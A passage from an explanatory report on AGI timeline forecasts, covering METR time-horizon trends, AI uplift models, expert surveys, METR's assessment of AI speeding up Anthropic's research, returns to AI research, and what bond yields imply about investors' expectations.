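A horizon of 27 hours has to double 2.6 times to reach a working month of 167 hours. The table starts from 27 hours in November 2026 and compares the latest doubling time with the older one, on the assumption that the 80% horizon is still a fifth as long.

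| Software tasks the AI can complete | Doublings needed | Every 3.6 months | Every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month long, half the time | 2.6 | September 2027 | mid-2028 |
| One year long, half the time | 6.2 | autumn 2028 | mid-2030 |
| One year long, 80% of the time | 8.5 | mid-2029 | late 2031 |
| Three years long, 80% of the time | 10.1 | late 2029 | late 2032 |

None of these rows is a forecast of AGI. Kwa and colleagues extrapolated only as far as month-long software tasks, which they expected AI to be able to complete between late 2028 and early 2031. The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026) describes enthusiasts who treat METR's chart as proof that AGI is close, although the tasks cover only programming and AI research. *METR Time Horizons* says the recent growth rate suggests a median of about three years to AGI, or early 2029.

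No one knows which time horizon would amount to AGI, or even to an Automated Coder. Daniel Kokotajlo, for example, cut the time horizon he requires for an Automated Coder from three years to one after using a new model. The AI Futures Project doubts that any finite number is right. A competent engineer can handle projects of any length, so an equally good AI might too. In that case, the trend would have to steepen before AI reached the engineer's level, and forecasts that assume a constant doubling time would give dates that are too late.

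Equal multiples of task length may also represent unequal amounts of progress. Nguyen and Fithian refitted METR's data for 228 tasks and 26 AI models, letting the curve bend. They found that tasks taking people two minutes are hardly easier for AI than tasks taking half an hour. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. The stretch between a few days and a year could also be easy, or unusually hard, but METR has too few tasks of that length to tell.

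### Errors in measuring long tasks

METR's estimates are least certain for long time horizons, which matter most to forecasters. METR (2026) enlarged its original set to 228 tasks in January, but only 31 took eight hours or more. Nguyen and Fithian note that 29% of the human times were values supplied by experts rather than valid measurements. Cotra adds that METR has had to guess human times more often for long tasks. When METR (2026) corrected a modelling mistake in March, its estimates of recent models' time horizons fell by up to 20%, while those for older models changed less.

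The post *How to game the METR plot* complains that only 14 tasks drove much of the discussion in 2025. It also argues that AI companies could raise their models' scores, perhaps unintentionally, because METR had published the tasks' topics.

These problems affect the dates less than one might expect. In the most thorough check, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis while treating the human times as uncertain. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but the horizons were less stable. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people's times would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3, and accounting for failed human attempts would raise them by 28 to 47%.

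A factor of 2.3 is about 1.2 doublings, so at the present pace it would shift a forecast by a little over four months. Setting the target at three years instead of one adds nearly six months. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave its harder tasks to stronger engineers. If it did, those tasks would look shorter than they are for a typical engineer, and horizons would be growing faster than the chart shows.

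### How well the tasks represent real work

A bigger objection is that METR's tasks are too neat. Each comes with complete instructions and needs little knowledge of the surrounding project. To test how much this matters, Kwa and colleagues scored their longer tasks on 16 kinds of messiness, such as limited resources or changing conditions. Among tasks of the same length, models did worse on the messier ones, but they improved at a similar pace on both groups. If real work follows the same pattern, messiness delays the forecast dates without slowing the trend.

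Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that the trend is slower in real work, using figures that OpenAI and Google have published about how their own staff use AI. Extrapolations from benchmark scores suggested that on 1 September 2026 the best AI could complete 26.7-hour tasks with 80% success. That is 133 times OpenAI's central estimate for real work inside the company, which implies an estimate of about 12 minutes. When Naam compares the same models on both measures, the gap shrinks to 33 times for OpenAI and 41 times for Google.

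A 33-fold gap is only about five doublings. At 3.6 months per doubling, a constant gap of that size would delay the forecast dates by about a year and a half. Naam's more damaging claim is that the gap is widening, because between June and October the horizon inside OpenAI grew much more slowly than the extrapolations. If that continues, no fixed delay will correct the forecasts. But his evidence covers only four months at one company. The benchmark figures in his comparison also come from converting Epoch Capabilities Index scores into time horizons, and that conversion may be inaccurate.

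Part of the gap may arise because forecasters measure task length by different people's time. When METR tested models on its own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix a problem as the code's maintainers. If a maintainer fixes a bug in 12 minutes and a contractor needs two hours, an AI that fixes the same bug has done a 12-minute task by the company's measure and a two-hour task by METR's. Naam discusses two other possible explanations, that employees may give AI some impossible tasks and that Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google.

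The level of METR's time horizons is therefore a poor guide to what AI can do in an office. Their growth is better evidence, but mainly about software tasks that a computer can check.

### The uplift model

Transformer's *Against the METR graph* notes that the AI Futures Project once called METR's tasks "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs". In August 2026 the project switched to preferring another measure, the uplift that AI gives to programmers at AI companies. Uplift has a more natural threshold for an Automated Coder. Nobody knows what time horizon an Automated Coder needs, but if a company would rather lose its engineers than its coding AI, the AI must be speeding up their work enormously.

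An uplift of 1x means that AI makes no difference, so the model tracks uplift minus 1, the extra speed that AI adds. It assumes that this quantity doubles at a fixed interval:

months to wait = doubling time × log₂((target uplift − 1) ÷ (present uplift − 1))

Kokotajlo's central estimates in August were a present uplift of 2x, a doubling time of five months and an uplift of 20x for an Automated Coder. The extra speed (the uplift minus 1) must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂(19), or about 4.25, doublings. At five months each, they would take about 21 months, so an Automated Coder would arrive around May 2028.

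Anthropic's staff surveys suggest a much shorter wait. The average answer in April 2026 was an uplift of 4x, up from 1.25x seven months earlier. Taken at face value, those answers mean that the extra speed (the uplift minus 1) was doubling every two months. The AI Futures Project lengthened this to about 3.6 months because the newest model at the time, Claude Mythos Preview, was unusually far ahead of the trend. (METR's latest doubling time for time horizons happens to be the same.) To go from 4x to the 20x uplift of an Automated Coder, the extra speed must grow from 3 to 19. That takes about 2.7 doublings, or just under ten months from April, so an Automated Coder would arrive in early 2027.

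The present uplift is the most disputed input. The table shows the time until an Automated Coder for several values of that uplift, with the target fixed at 20x.

| Present uplift | Basis | Doubling every 5 months | Doubling every 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.04x | Low result from METR's second programmer study | 44 months | 32 months |
| 1.2x | High result from the same study | 33 months | 24 months |
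| 2x | Kokotajlo's estimate, August 2026 | 21 months | 15 months |
| 4x | Anthropic staff survey, April 2026 | 13 months | 10 months |
| 10x | Cotra's estimate for Anthropic's researchers, November 2026 | 5 months | 4 months |

The last estimate comes from *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026). Cotra inferred it from the speed of Anthropic's progress and considers it very uncertain, though the company's staff informally report about 12x. Her estimate covers all research work, not only coding, so it may not be the right input for this model. The METR results are probably too low because enthusiasts were reluctant to take part.

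With the same target and doubling time, the wait ranges from five months to almost four years. A programmer would hardly notice the difference between an uplift of 1.04x and one of 1.2x, yet it changes the date by nearly a year, because a 20% gain is five times a 4% gain. The target matters much less. Raising it from 20x to 32x, the figure the project's full model uses for an Automated Coder, adds only three and a half months at the slower doubling time.

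Exaggeration by staff distorts a forecast's starting point more than its growth rate. If staff always claimed three times the extra speed they really got, they would report 4x when the truth was 2x. Their answers would still show the correct doubling time, and the forecast date would need to move later by only about 1.6 doublings. The growth rate would be wrong only if the exaggeration had grown.

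The extra speed may not keep doubling. By Amdahl's law, a 20x uplift is possible only if AI takes over at least 95% of the time that the work used to require, whereas 2x requires only half. Each doubling of the extra speed therefore requires the work left to people to shrink, by a third the first time and by close to half in later doublings. If the last few per cent consists of checking whether the AI has misunderstood the goal, progress could stall well short of 20x. Brendan Halstead, one of the model's builders, worries that uplift might grow more slowly once the main obstacle is an AI's judgement or trustworthiness instead of its technical skill.

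The project's full model replaces the steady doubling with an S-shaped curve for the share of coding tasks that AI can do. It also combines uplift with time horizons and revenue. Kokotajlo was somewhat more confident because all three gave nearly the same date for an Automated Coder. Their agreement is weaker support than it seems, because he had guessed the inputs for all three and the same expectations may have influenced each guess.

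### An Automated Coder is not AGI

An Automated Coder only has to do an AI company's software work, while AGI also has to handle work such as managing staff, negotiating contracts and diagnosing illness. Even AI research takes more than coding, because someone must decide which experiments are worth running. The AI Futures Project calls this skill research taste.

The project therefore also forecasts later milestones. One is a superhuman AI researcher, with which a company would do better using AI alone than using the world's best human researchers without AI. The last is top-expert-dominating AI, a stricter standard than AGI as defined here, so AGI could arrive earlier.

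In April 2026, Kokotajlo expected about a year between an Automated Coder and top-expert-dominating AI, while Eli Lifland expected about three. Lifland's date for an Automated Coder was also two years later than Kokotajlo's, which put his date for top-expert-dominating AI four years later. Agreeing on when an Automated Coder would arrive would therefore have closed only half of that four-year gap.

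### Models based on computing power

Older forecasts often started from computing power. In Ajeya Cotra and Joseph Carlsmith's "biological anchors" approach, forecasters estimate how much computation it would take to train a transformative AI, using the human brain as one reference point. They then project when a company will be able to afford that much, as hardware gets cheaper and algorithms need less computation. The method is weak because estimates of the computation needed can differ by factors of thousands.

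The AI Futures Model also uses computing power, multiplied by improvements in algorithms, as its basic measure of progress. It adds a feedback loop in which better AI speeds up research, which in turn produces better AI. METR (2026) noted in February that one of its researchers had published a simplified version. Its median date for automating 99% of AI research was about 2032.

In November the AI Futures Project fitted its model to new evidence by simulating many possible futures with different inputs and keeping only those in which AI was already speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. According to Lifland and colleagues, half of the remaining simulations had a superhuman AI researcher by February 2027. When the project also required a speedup of 1.2 times in May, the dates moved later, because the remaining simulations no longer typically showed such a sharp rise since the spring.

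This method uses the new evidence well if the model is sound. But even in Kokotajlo's version, the fastest of the project's forecasts, an acceleration that large by November had less than a 4% chance. Such an unexpected observation is also a reason to suspect that the model is wrong, and if it is, its rarest simulations may be a poor guide to the next few months. Lifland and colleagues looked for faults in the model and reached no firm conclusion.

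They therefore also tried simpler methods. Extending recent growth in research taste in a straight line gives a date of July or September 2027 for a superhuman AI researcher, depending on how the calculation treats uncertain inputs. Extending Anthropic's figures for how much of its research AI has automated gives late 2027. Fitting an exponential trend to staff-reported uplift gives mid-2028. The dates are close together, but the methods are far from independent, since nearly all of them use information about a single company.

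### Surveys and crowd forecasts

In an expert survey, each respondent can weigh all these considerations and others that no model includes. For *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel in April and May when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert answer was 2050, assuming this happens this century.

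Crowd forecasts pool the answers of many people, who need not be specialists, in the hope that their errors will cancel out. The superforecasters on the institute's panel are one such crowd, and their median forecast was 2047.

The phrase "assuming that this happens this century" makes both dates earlier. If a forecaster gives a 20% chance that it won't happen by 2100, her overall probability reaches 50% only in the year when the conditional probability reaches 62.5%.

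### Why the dates are decades apart

The table compares the forecasts, which concern different milestones.

| Method | Milestone | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Time horizons doubling every 3.6 months | Month-long software tasks, half the time | September 2027 |
| Growth in time horizons, as judged in *METR Time Horizons* | AGI | early 2029 |
| Uplift model with Kokotajlo's August estimates | Automated Coder | May 2028 |
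| Trend in self-reported uplift | Superhuman AI researcher | mid-2028 |
| AI Futures Model, fitted to the November evidence | Superhuman AI researcher | February 2027 |
| AI Futures Project's overall judgement, November | AI that automates all white-collar work | 35–65% chance before 2028 |
| Superforecasters, April and May | AI better than 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2047 |
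| Experts, April and May | The same | 2050 |

The AI Futures Project's date is about two decades earlier than the panel's, though their milestones are nearly the same. If anything, the project's milestone is harder to reach, because its AI must match top experts, while the panel's has to beat only the 90th percentile. The difference in definitions therefore can't explain the gap.

The project's forecast assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI down. A panel member who expects governments to hold back development could name a later date without disagreeing about the technology. But only a very long slowdown would account for most of a twenty-year gap.

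The panel also answered before the evidence that led the AI Futures Project to bring its dates forward in November, so some panelists would presumably give earlier dates now. But Kokotajlo's median for top-expert-dominating AI was already mid-2029 in April, when the institute began polling, and Lifland's was mid-2033. Those dates are 14 to 20 years earlier than the panel's, so newer information explains only a small part of the difference.

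The larger reason is probably that the two groups extrapolate differently from software to other work. The AI Futures Project starts with programming and AI research, where progress is fastest, and expects AI that excels at research to master other cognitive work soon afterwards. The panel's question covers *every* mainly non-physical occupation, so its members have to consider the hardest ones to automate, and a single such occupation could delay the date by years. They may also give more weight to how slowly earlier technologies replaced people, although the question is about what AI can do.

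METR's judgement tasks are directly relevant to this disagreement. A forecast of 2050 would be hard to defend if models were as good at choosing research directions as they are at fixing code, as would a forecast of 2027 if they had made no progress on judgement. At one such task, models have improved within a year from clearly inadequate to borderline. This is compatible with both dates, but it makes a wait of more than twenty years seem long.

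The AI Futures Project's dates also depend on how much AI is already accelerating AI research. Its main source for this is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), from which Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Panel members who read the published version would therefore still have had to trust METR on the step that moved the project's dates the most.

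## Is AI already speeding up AI research?

Speeding up AI research, unlike speeding up legal work, can lead to further speedups, because the research produces better AI, which can then do more of the research. Most people who expect AGI within a few years rely on this feedback loop, so for them the speed of research at a few AI companies matters more than any change in national productivity. Those companies employ so few people that their research could double in speed without visibly affecting national output per hour.

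### When the loop accelerates

Better AI can speed up AI research, but new ideas also get harder to find. For example, researchers can remove duplicated text from their training data only once, and the next improvement usually takes more effort. Progress accelerates only if better AI adds research effort faster than the problems get harder.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, collects estimates of the returns to this effort. The returns, *r*, are the number of times AI software doubles in efficiency when the total research effort so far doubles. Efficiency here means how much useful work a company gets from the same computing power. Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. Then:

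time to the next doubling = time to the last doubling × 2^((1 − r) ÷ r)

The table applies this formula to three published estimates, assuming that the first doubling takes a year.

| Returns to research | First doubling | Second | Third | Tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.83 (from computer chess) | 12 months | 13.8 months | 15.9 months | 43 months |
| 1.07 (Tadepalli's own estimate) | 12 months | 11.5 months | 11.0 months | 8 months |
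| 1.89 (from language models) | 12 months | 8.7 months | 6.2 months | 19 days |

In this simple model, the feedback loop weakens if *r* is below one, and progress accelerates without limit if *r* is above one. But at 1.07, progress accelerates so slowly that the tenth doubling still takes eight months. An *r* above one would therefore not be enough to bring AGI soon.

In practice, the stock of chips is growing. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, says that computing power is tripling every year. Rapid growth in chips can sustain progress even when *r* is below one, but less so if companies can no longer buy or power enough of them. Chips can also limit the loop directly, because researchers need them to test ideas, and adding AI researchers would help little if they had no chips to run experiments on.

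### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best evidence that AI is already speeding up AI research comes from METR's assessment of Anthropic, published in November 2026. METR staff worked on it from 12 August to 29 October, with the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time. They interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, headcount and AI use (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). Anthropic let METR use its models for free but did not pay it. METR is a nonprofit funded by donations (Chan and Huamani, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, 2026).

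METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. The main published measure is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, AECI scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

The interval doesn't cover every source of uncertainty. Other ways of analysing the data give estimates from 1.1, which would be hard to notice, to 2.9. The conclusion also depends on which models are included. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the public models alone could fit a single jump with Claude Mythos Preview and no lasting change of pace. Including the models that Anthropic has kept internal makes that explanation much harder to defend.

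When METR included models from all developers, its estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which would exaggerate its acceleration, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do, so benchmark comparisons could understate its progress. The mix of tests may also matter. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd tentatively guesses that Anthropic's index contains more coding and agent tasks than Epoch AI's, which depends more on mathematics at the top end.

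METR guessed that AI caused most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%. If progress is 1.9 times as fast, AI would account for 0.72 of the extra 0.9, so AI alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast. METR thought other causes had probably contributed to the first part of the acceleration, in late 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year.

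Outsiders can't check the 80% figure because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still share its main conclusions and disclose which findings depended on the redacted evidence. METR added that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's own researchers were also unsure how to combine it.

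METR's record gives some reason to trust its judgement. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic report on the risks of automated research. It agreed that the risk was very low but found the evidence inadequate. It thought the staff survey showed little because the sample was small and the questions were too coarse, and it found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". The November result also surprised informed outsiders. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, according to Mowshowitz.

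Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold that is crossed when progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI automation is a plausible cause. Cotra thinks METR's findings show that Anthropic has already crossed it, while Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

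Anthropic said in its public August report that AI was not yet speeding up research by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two and called a higher figure plausible, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is trivial compared with the uncertainty in either number. It affects what Anthropic must disclose or do under its policy, but hardly matters for a forecast of AGI.

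### Anthropic's own figures

In a securities filing in October 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude had written over 90% of the company's code contributions in September. Claude's share had been about 80% in June, when The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* covered the company's earlier figures. Anthropic also reported in the filing that each engineer had contributed over 45 times as much code a day in the third quarter as in 2024.

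The 45-fold increase is large even compared with Anthropic's earlier figures. According to data Kwa collected, code per contributor was 2.5 times its 2021–2024 average at the end of 2025, 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and 8 times in the second. If the latest figure counts the same thing, output per person grew more than fivefold in one quarter. Useful research can hardly have grown as fast, so Anthropic either changed how it counted or began producing a lot of code that was much less useful.

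Anthropic's estimate of how much research Claude leads is closer to the quantity that matters. It rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. To calculate it, the company divided its work on AI models into 378 categories, weighted each by the staff time it takes, and had its own models rate how far AI had automated each one. Claude still worked under human supervision. As Tadepalli points out, Anthropic published only the totals, so outsiders can't tell whether the automated categories include choosing research directions or mostly consist of running tests.

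By Amdahl's law, handing 26% of the work to an AI that finishes it instantly would make research only 1.35 times as fast. A larger speed-up would require AI to help people a great deal with the other 74%.

Anthropic has also tested research judgement by comparing Claude's choice of next step with a human researcher's at difficult points in real projects. The Next Web reports that Claude matched the human 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. This is better evidence of research judgement than the amount of code written. But choosing one next step is easier than running a project for months, and the test may overstate Claude's ability because people are most likely to choose poorly at difficult points.

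### From 45 times the code to twice the progress

Kwa estimated how eight times as much code could affect research, and Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains how researchers' speed then affects AI progress. The same method can be applied to 45 times as much code.

The calculation first adjusts for AI making code longer. In METR's first experiment with programmers, those allowed to use AI wrote about 1.83 times as many lines for comparable jobs. This estimate is rough (the interval is 1.22 to 2.57) and comes from much older AI. If it still holds, 45 times as many lines are equivalent to about 25 times as much code written without AI.

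Researchers also spend time reading, thinking and planning experiments. Kwa assumes that coding took half their time before AI. He uses a standard economic formula in which each kind of work becomes less valuable as people do more of it without doing more of the other:

researcher uplift = (increase in code)^(share of time once spent coding)

With a share of one half, the uplift is the square root of 25, or about 5x, because a researcher with 25 times as much code still has a limited number of good ideas to test with it.

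Testing ideas takes computing power too, so research doesn't become five times as fast. Redwood's formula, which Greenblatt calls a rough guess, is:

speed of research = (researcher uplift)^0.55 × (increase in computing power)^0.45

With the same computing power, a 5x uplift makes research about 2.4 times as fast. And research is only one source of AI progress. Greenblatt attributes about two thirds of progress to better algorithms and one third to larger training runs, which AI help does not speed up in this calculation:

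speed of AI progress = (2/3 × speed of research) + 1/3

| | From 8 times the code | From 45 times the code |
|---|---|---|
| After allowing for wordier code | 4.4x | 25x |
| Researcher uplift | 2.1x | 5.0x |
| Speed of research | 1.5x | 2.4x |
| Speed of AI progress | 1.3x | 1.9x |

The last figure matches METR's estimate partly by luck. Greenblatt considers exponents for labour from 0.3 to 0.7 somewhat plausible, which would give AI progress of 1.4 to 2.4 times the old rate. The assumption about how well code can replace other research work also matters more than it used to. Kwa found that an eightfold increase in code implied nearly the same researcher uplift whether code was a good or poor substitute, because of a coincidence in the mathematics. This no longer holds for a 45-fold increase. Without the discount for wordiness, his formulas then give an uplift of about 3.7x if code is a poor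 substitute and 12x if it is a good one.

The calculation may overstate the gain because people use AI to write code they would never have bothered to write by hand. Kwa's examples from METR include building a web page for watching AI agents run and redoing all of a project's statistics for a single check. Epoch AI makes a similar point about engineers who use OpenAI's coding agent. People also have to review the code, and The Decoder reports that this had become a bottleneck at Anthropic by the time the company published its figures in mid-2026.

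On the other hand, the calculation counts only AI's help with code. If AI also makes the rest of a researcher's work 1.3 times as fast, the total uplift in Kwa's formula rises by 14%.

Cotra instead starts from METR's finding and estimates how much faster researchers would have to work to produce it. Larger training runs supply some of the progress, so doubling the total rate requires algorithms to improve perhaps two to three times as fast. If labour and computing power matter equally to finding those improvements, researchers must work four to nine times as fast. Her estimate for today is higher, about 10 times, because several months of faster progress have already used up some of the easier ideas.

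The estimate based on code is therefore about 5x and the one based on METR's finding is about 10x, though both depend on similar assumptions. Both are far above Greenblatt's estimate from spring 2026, when Anthropic had Claude Mythos Preview. He put researcher uplift at about 1.55x, which in his model speeds up AI progress by less than 20%. Either AI became far more helpful to researchers in about half a year, or one of the estimates is badly wrong.

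### Other explanations for the acceleration

According to Lorica, METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. But companies also use chips for experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that METR attributed to AI some of the acceleration that came from those chips. If AI lets researchers produce ideas twice as fast, a sensible company will give them twice as many chips to test the ideas. In Greenblatt's formula, labour then contributes 55% of the speed-up and chips contribute 45%. Splitting the 80% of the acceleration that METR attributed to AI in those proportions gives 44% to AI and 36% to chips.

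Nobody outside Anthropic can confirm that it expanded its experiments in this way. If it did, AI still made the extra chips worth having, so METR's 80% could be a fair answer to what set off the change. The distinction matters more for future progress, because if each gain in researchers' speed needs a matching increase in chips, the loop can run only as fast as Anthropic can buy chips or divert them from serving customers.

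Hiring is a less convincing explanation. Staff numbers at the leading AI companies have more than doubled each year since late 2022, according to figures Tadepalli cites. But steady hiring already contributed to the earlier rate of progress, so only faster hiring could have raised that rate. Even if Anthropic had doubled its staff on top of its usual growth, and the new hires had helped as much as doubling everyone's working speed, progress would be only 1.3 times as fast under Greenblatt's formulas. In practice, new hires help less than that because they duplicate work and need to be managed.

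The blogger nostalgebraist argues in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, that Anthropic's acceleration may instead come from a training method that OpenAI adopted a year earlier. OpenAI's scores on the ordinary Epoch Capabilities Index began rising about twice as fast in the second half of 2024, around when it introduced reasoning models, which it trained to work through a problem before answering. Anthropic's scores sped up similarly only in late 2025. Few people thought AI agents had caused OpenAI's acceleration, because the agents of 2024 were not good enough.

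This account fits METR's view that other causes contributed in late 2025. It also fits the concern about benchmarks, because reasoning training works best on tasks with checkable answers, which make up most of AECI. It fits METR's view of the most recent months less well, but METR's reasons for thinking that AI now sustains the faster pace are in the redacted evidence.

The published scores cover too short a period to show whether the rate of progress rose once, as expected from a new training method, or is still rising, as expected from a feedback loop. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) redraws METR's graph and finds that a one-time jump with the first Mythos model, followed by a trend 1.63 times as steep as before, also fits the data well. If that pattern is right, AI could still be speeding up research, but by less than METR's main estimate suggests.

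### Cheaper AI and more capable AI

If the next AI model is no better than the last but costs a tenth as much to run, a company could run ten times as many AI researchers on the same chips. Many models of the feedback loop treat having more researchers as equivalent to having better ones. Tadepalli objects that, by this logic, enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

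He therefore separates efficiency, the amount of research AI can do with a given amount of computing power, from capability, the share of research tasks it can do. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit overall progress, and if only capability improves, the company has to spread the same computing power over more tasks. Progress can keep accelerating on a fixed stock of chips only if the returns on both efficiency and capability are above one.

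Tadepalli estimates returns of 3.45 for capability (95% interval 0.60 to 8.22) and 1.07 for efficiency (0.45 to 2.52), both very uncertain. Both returns exceeded 1 in 49% of 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn from the published evidence. He warns against reading the 49% as a probability, since the data are noisy and mostly describe AI development before the current acceleration. He has more trust in another result, that returns were lower for efficiency than for capability in 80% of the simulations.

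Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson count doing an existing task better as a gain in capability, while Tadepalli counts it as a gain in efficiency. Tadepalli assumes that quality and cost are interchangeable within a task. That seems reasonable for cleaning data but doubtful for choosing an experiment, where one excellent choice may be worth more than any number of adequate ones. If such tasks matter a great deal, his model could miss gains from better judgement.

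His model also leaves out the need for chips to run experiments and training, and a shortage of them could stop the loop even if both returns were above one. Efficiency is also hard to measure. Epoch AI warns that relaxing some of the statistical assumptions could change estimates of efficiency growth by close to a factor of ten. Much of the measured progress may have come from better data, or from a few inventions that help more in larger training runs and so would help less at a company that could not keep adding chips.

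METR's benchmark finding mainly concerns what the best models can do, but the weaker condition in Tadepalli's analysis is efficiency. He assumed that time horizons double every 131 days. Using METR's newer figure of 3.6 months would raise his capability returns from 3.45 to about 4.1 but leave efficiency returns at 1.07. He calculates that knowing the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether the loop can sustain itself, while knowing the true growth rate of time horizons would remove almost none.

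## Do investment, revenue and interest rates point to AGI soon?

Outsiders can't inspect most of the evidence about how fast Anthropic's research is moving, but they can see where investors and companies put their money. If most investors expected AGI within a few years and thought it would cause explosive economic growth, real interest rates should be much higher than they are now. AI companies' revenue and spending are growing very fast, but both could grow this fast without AGI.

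### Why expecting AGI should raise interest rates

Someone who earns $50,000 a year and expects her income to grow by 30% a year will earn about $186,000 in five years. She has little reason to save now and good reason to borrow. If most people expected this, borrowers would compete for scarce savings and push up real interest rates, which are interest rates after inflation. People who expected AI to kill everyone would also save less, since they would not be alive to spend the money. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) make this argument in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*. They start from a standard formula:

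real interest rate = impatience + (growth in consumption × aversion to uneven consumption)

Impatience is how much people prefer spending now to spending later, and it includes the chance that they will die first. Aversion to uneven consumption is how much they dislike being poor at one time and rich at another. If impatience is 1% and aversion is 1, growth of 1% a year gives a real interest rate of 2%, and growth of 30% gives 31%. A 1% yearly risk of extinction would add about one percentage point to either rate.

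Investors are uncertain about AI, so the rate should reflect how likely they think explosive growth is. Suppose they expect five more years of 1% growth, followed by either five more of the same or five years at 30%. The formula then implies these yearly real returns on a ten-year bond:

| Probability of explosive growth after five years | Ten-year real yield |
|---|---|
| 0% | 2.0% |
| 10% | 2.8% |
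| 20% | 3.7% |
| 50% | 6.8% |
| 100% | 16.5% |

The yield rises slowly at first because a safe bond is most valuable to people if AI does not make them rich, and they still want to save for that possibility while it remains likely.

The ten-year real yield on US government bonds was 2.91% on 2 December 2026 (EconoTimes, *U.S. 10-Year Real Yield Climbs to 2.91%*, 2026). In the example, which assumes the yield would be 2% without AI, that corresponds to a probability of about 11%. If the yield without AI would be 2.5%, the probability falls to about 5%, and economists can't estimate that yield to within half a percentage point. Today's yields are therefore hard to reconcile with investors thinking explosive growth by the early 2030s is likely, but they don't show whether investors put the chance at 10% or 5%.

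Interest rates are even less informative about AGI that doesn't cause explosive growth. The median economist in Karger and colleagues' survey expected rapid AI progress to add about one percentage point to growth in the late 2040s. By the formula, investors who agreed would want interest rates only about one percentage point higher for those years, even if they were certain that AGI was coming.

### Why real yields have risen

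In the online post that became their paper, Chow and colleagues noted that 30- to 50-year real interest rates were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within that time or markets were badly underestimating it. Real yields have since climbed, and by August 2026 the 30-year US real yield was around 3%, close to its highest in 18 years (Robertson, 2026, *Analysis-AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets*).

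AI companies borrow to build data centres, which can raise bond yields even if nobody expects AGI. Companies such as Alphabet, Amazon and Meta had issued almost $220 billion of bonds by mid-August 2026, compared with $108 billion in all of 2025. But the US government was on course to borrow about $1.9 trillion over the year. The economist Robin Brooks argues in *Is the AI Buildout Pushing Up Yields?* (2026) that data on national saving and investment point overwhelmingly to the budget deficit as the cause of higher yields.

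The bank ING gives AI a larger role, estimating that it explains about a fifth of the recent rise in long-term US Treasury yields (*AI is quietly driving US Treasury yields higher*, The News International, 2026). ING attributes about 70% of that effect to expectations of higher productivity, which would then account for roughly a seventh of the total rise. Investors can expect higher productivity without believing in AGI. In *AI, Productivity, and Rates*, Klein (2026) doubts that markets are pricing in a lasting productivity boom. He argues that real rates today are too low for a repeat of the last one, when output per hour grew by 3.6% a year for about eight years. ING notes that the ten-year real yield reached 4% in the dot-com period.

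In November, AI shares fell sharply as investors worried about tighter rules for data centres. If AI had been pushing up long-term yields, those yields should have fallen too, but they hardly moved, as Brooks shows in *How the AI Sell-Off Reveals Fiscal Strain* (2026). This is some evidence that AI wasn't raising yields, though it covers only one week, and investors could have lowered their forecasts of AI companies' profits without changing their forecasts of national growth.

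### What bond yields do when a new model comes out

Researchers can partly separate AI's effect on interest rates from that of deficits by looking at the days around AI news. In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi (2026) examine how US bond yields changed around 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 when Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. They compare these changes with those around thousands of sets of randomly chosen dates from the same years.

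Long-term yields fell around the releases, by more than 0.1 percentage points for some bonds, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The falls were statistically significant in a window of 15 trading days on either side of the releases, even after correcting for the number of bonds tested, but not in a window of 30 days on either side.

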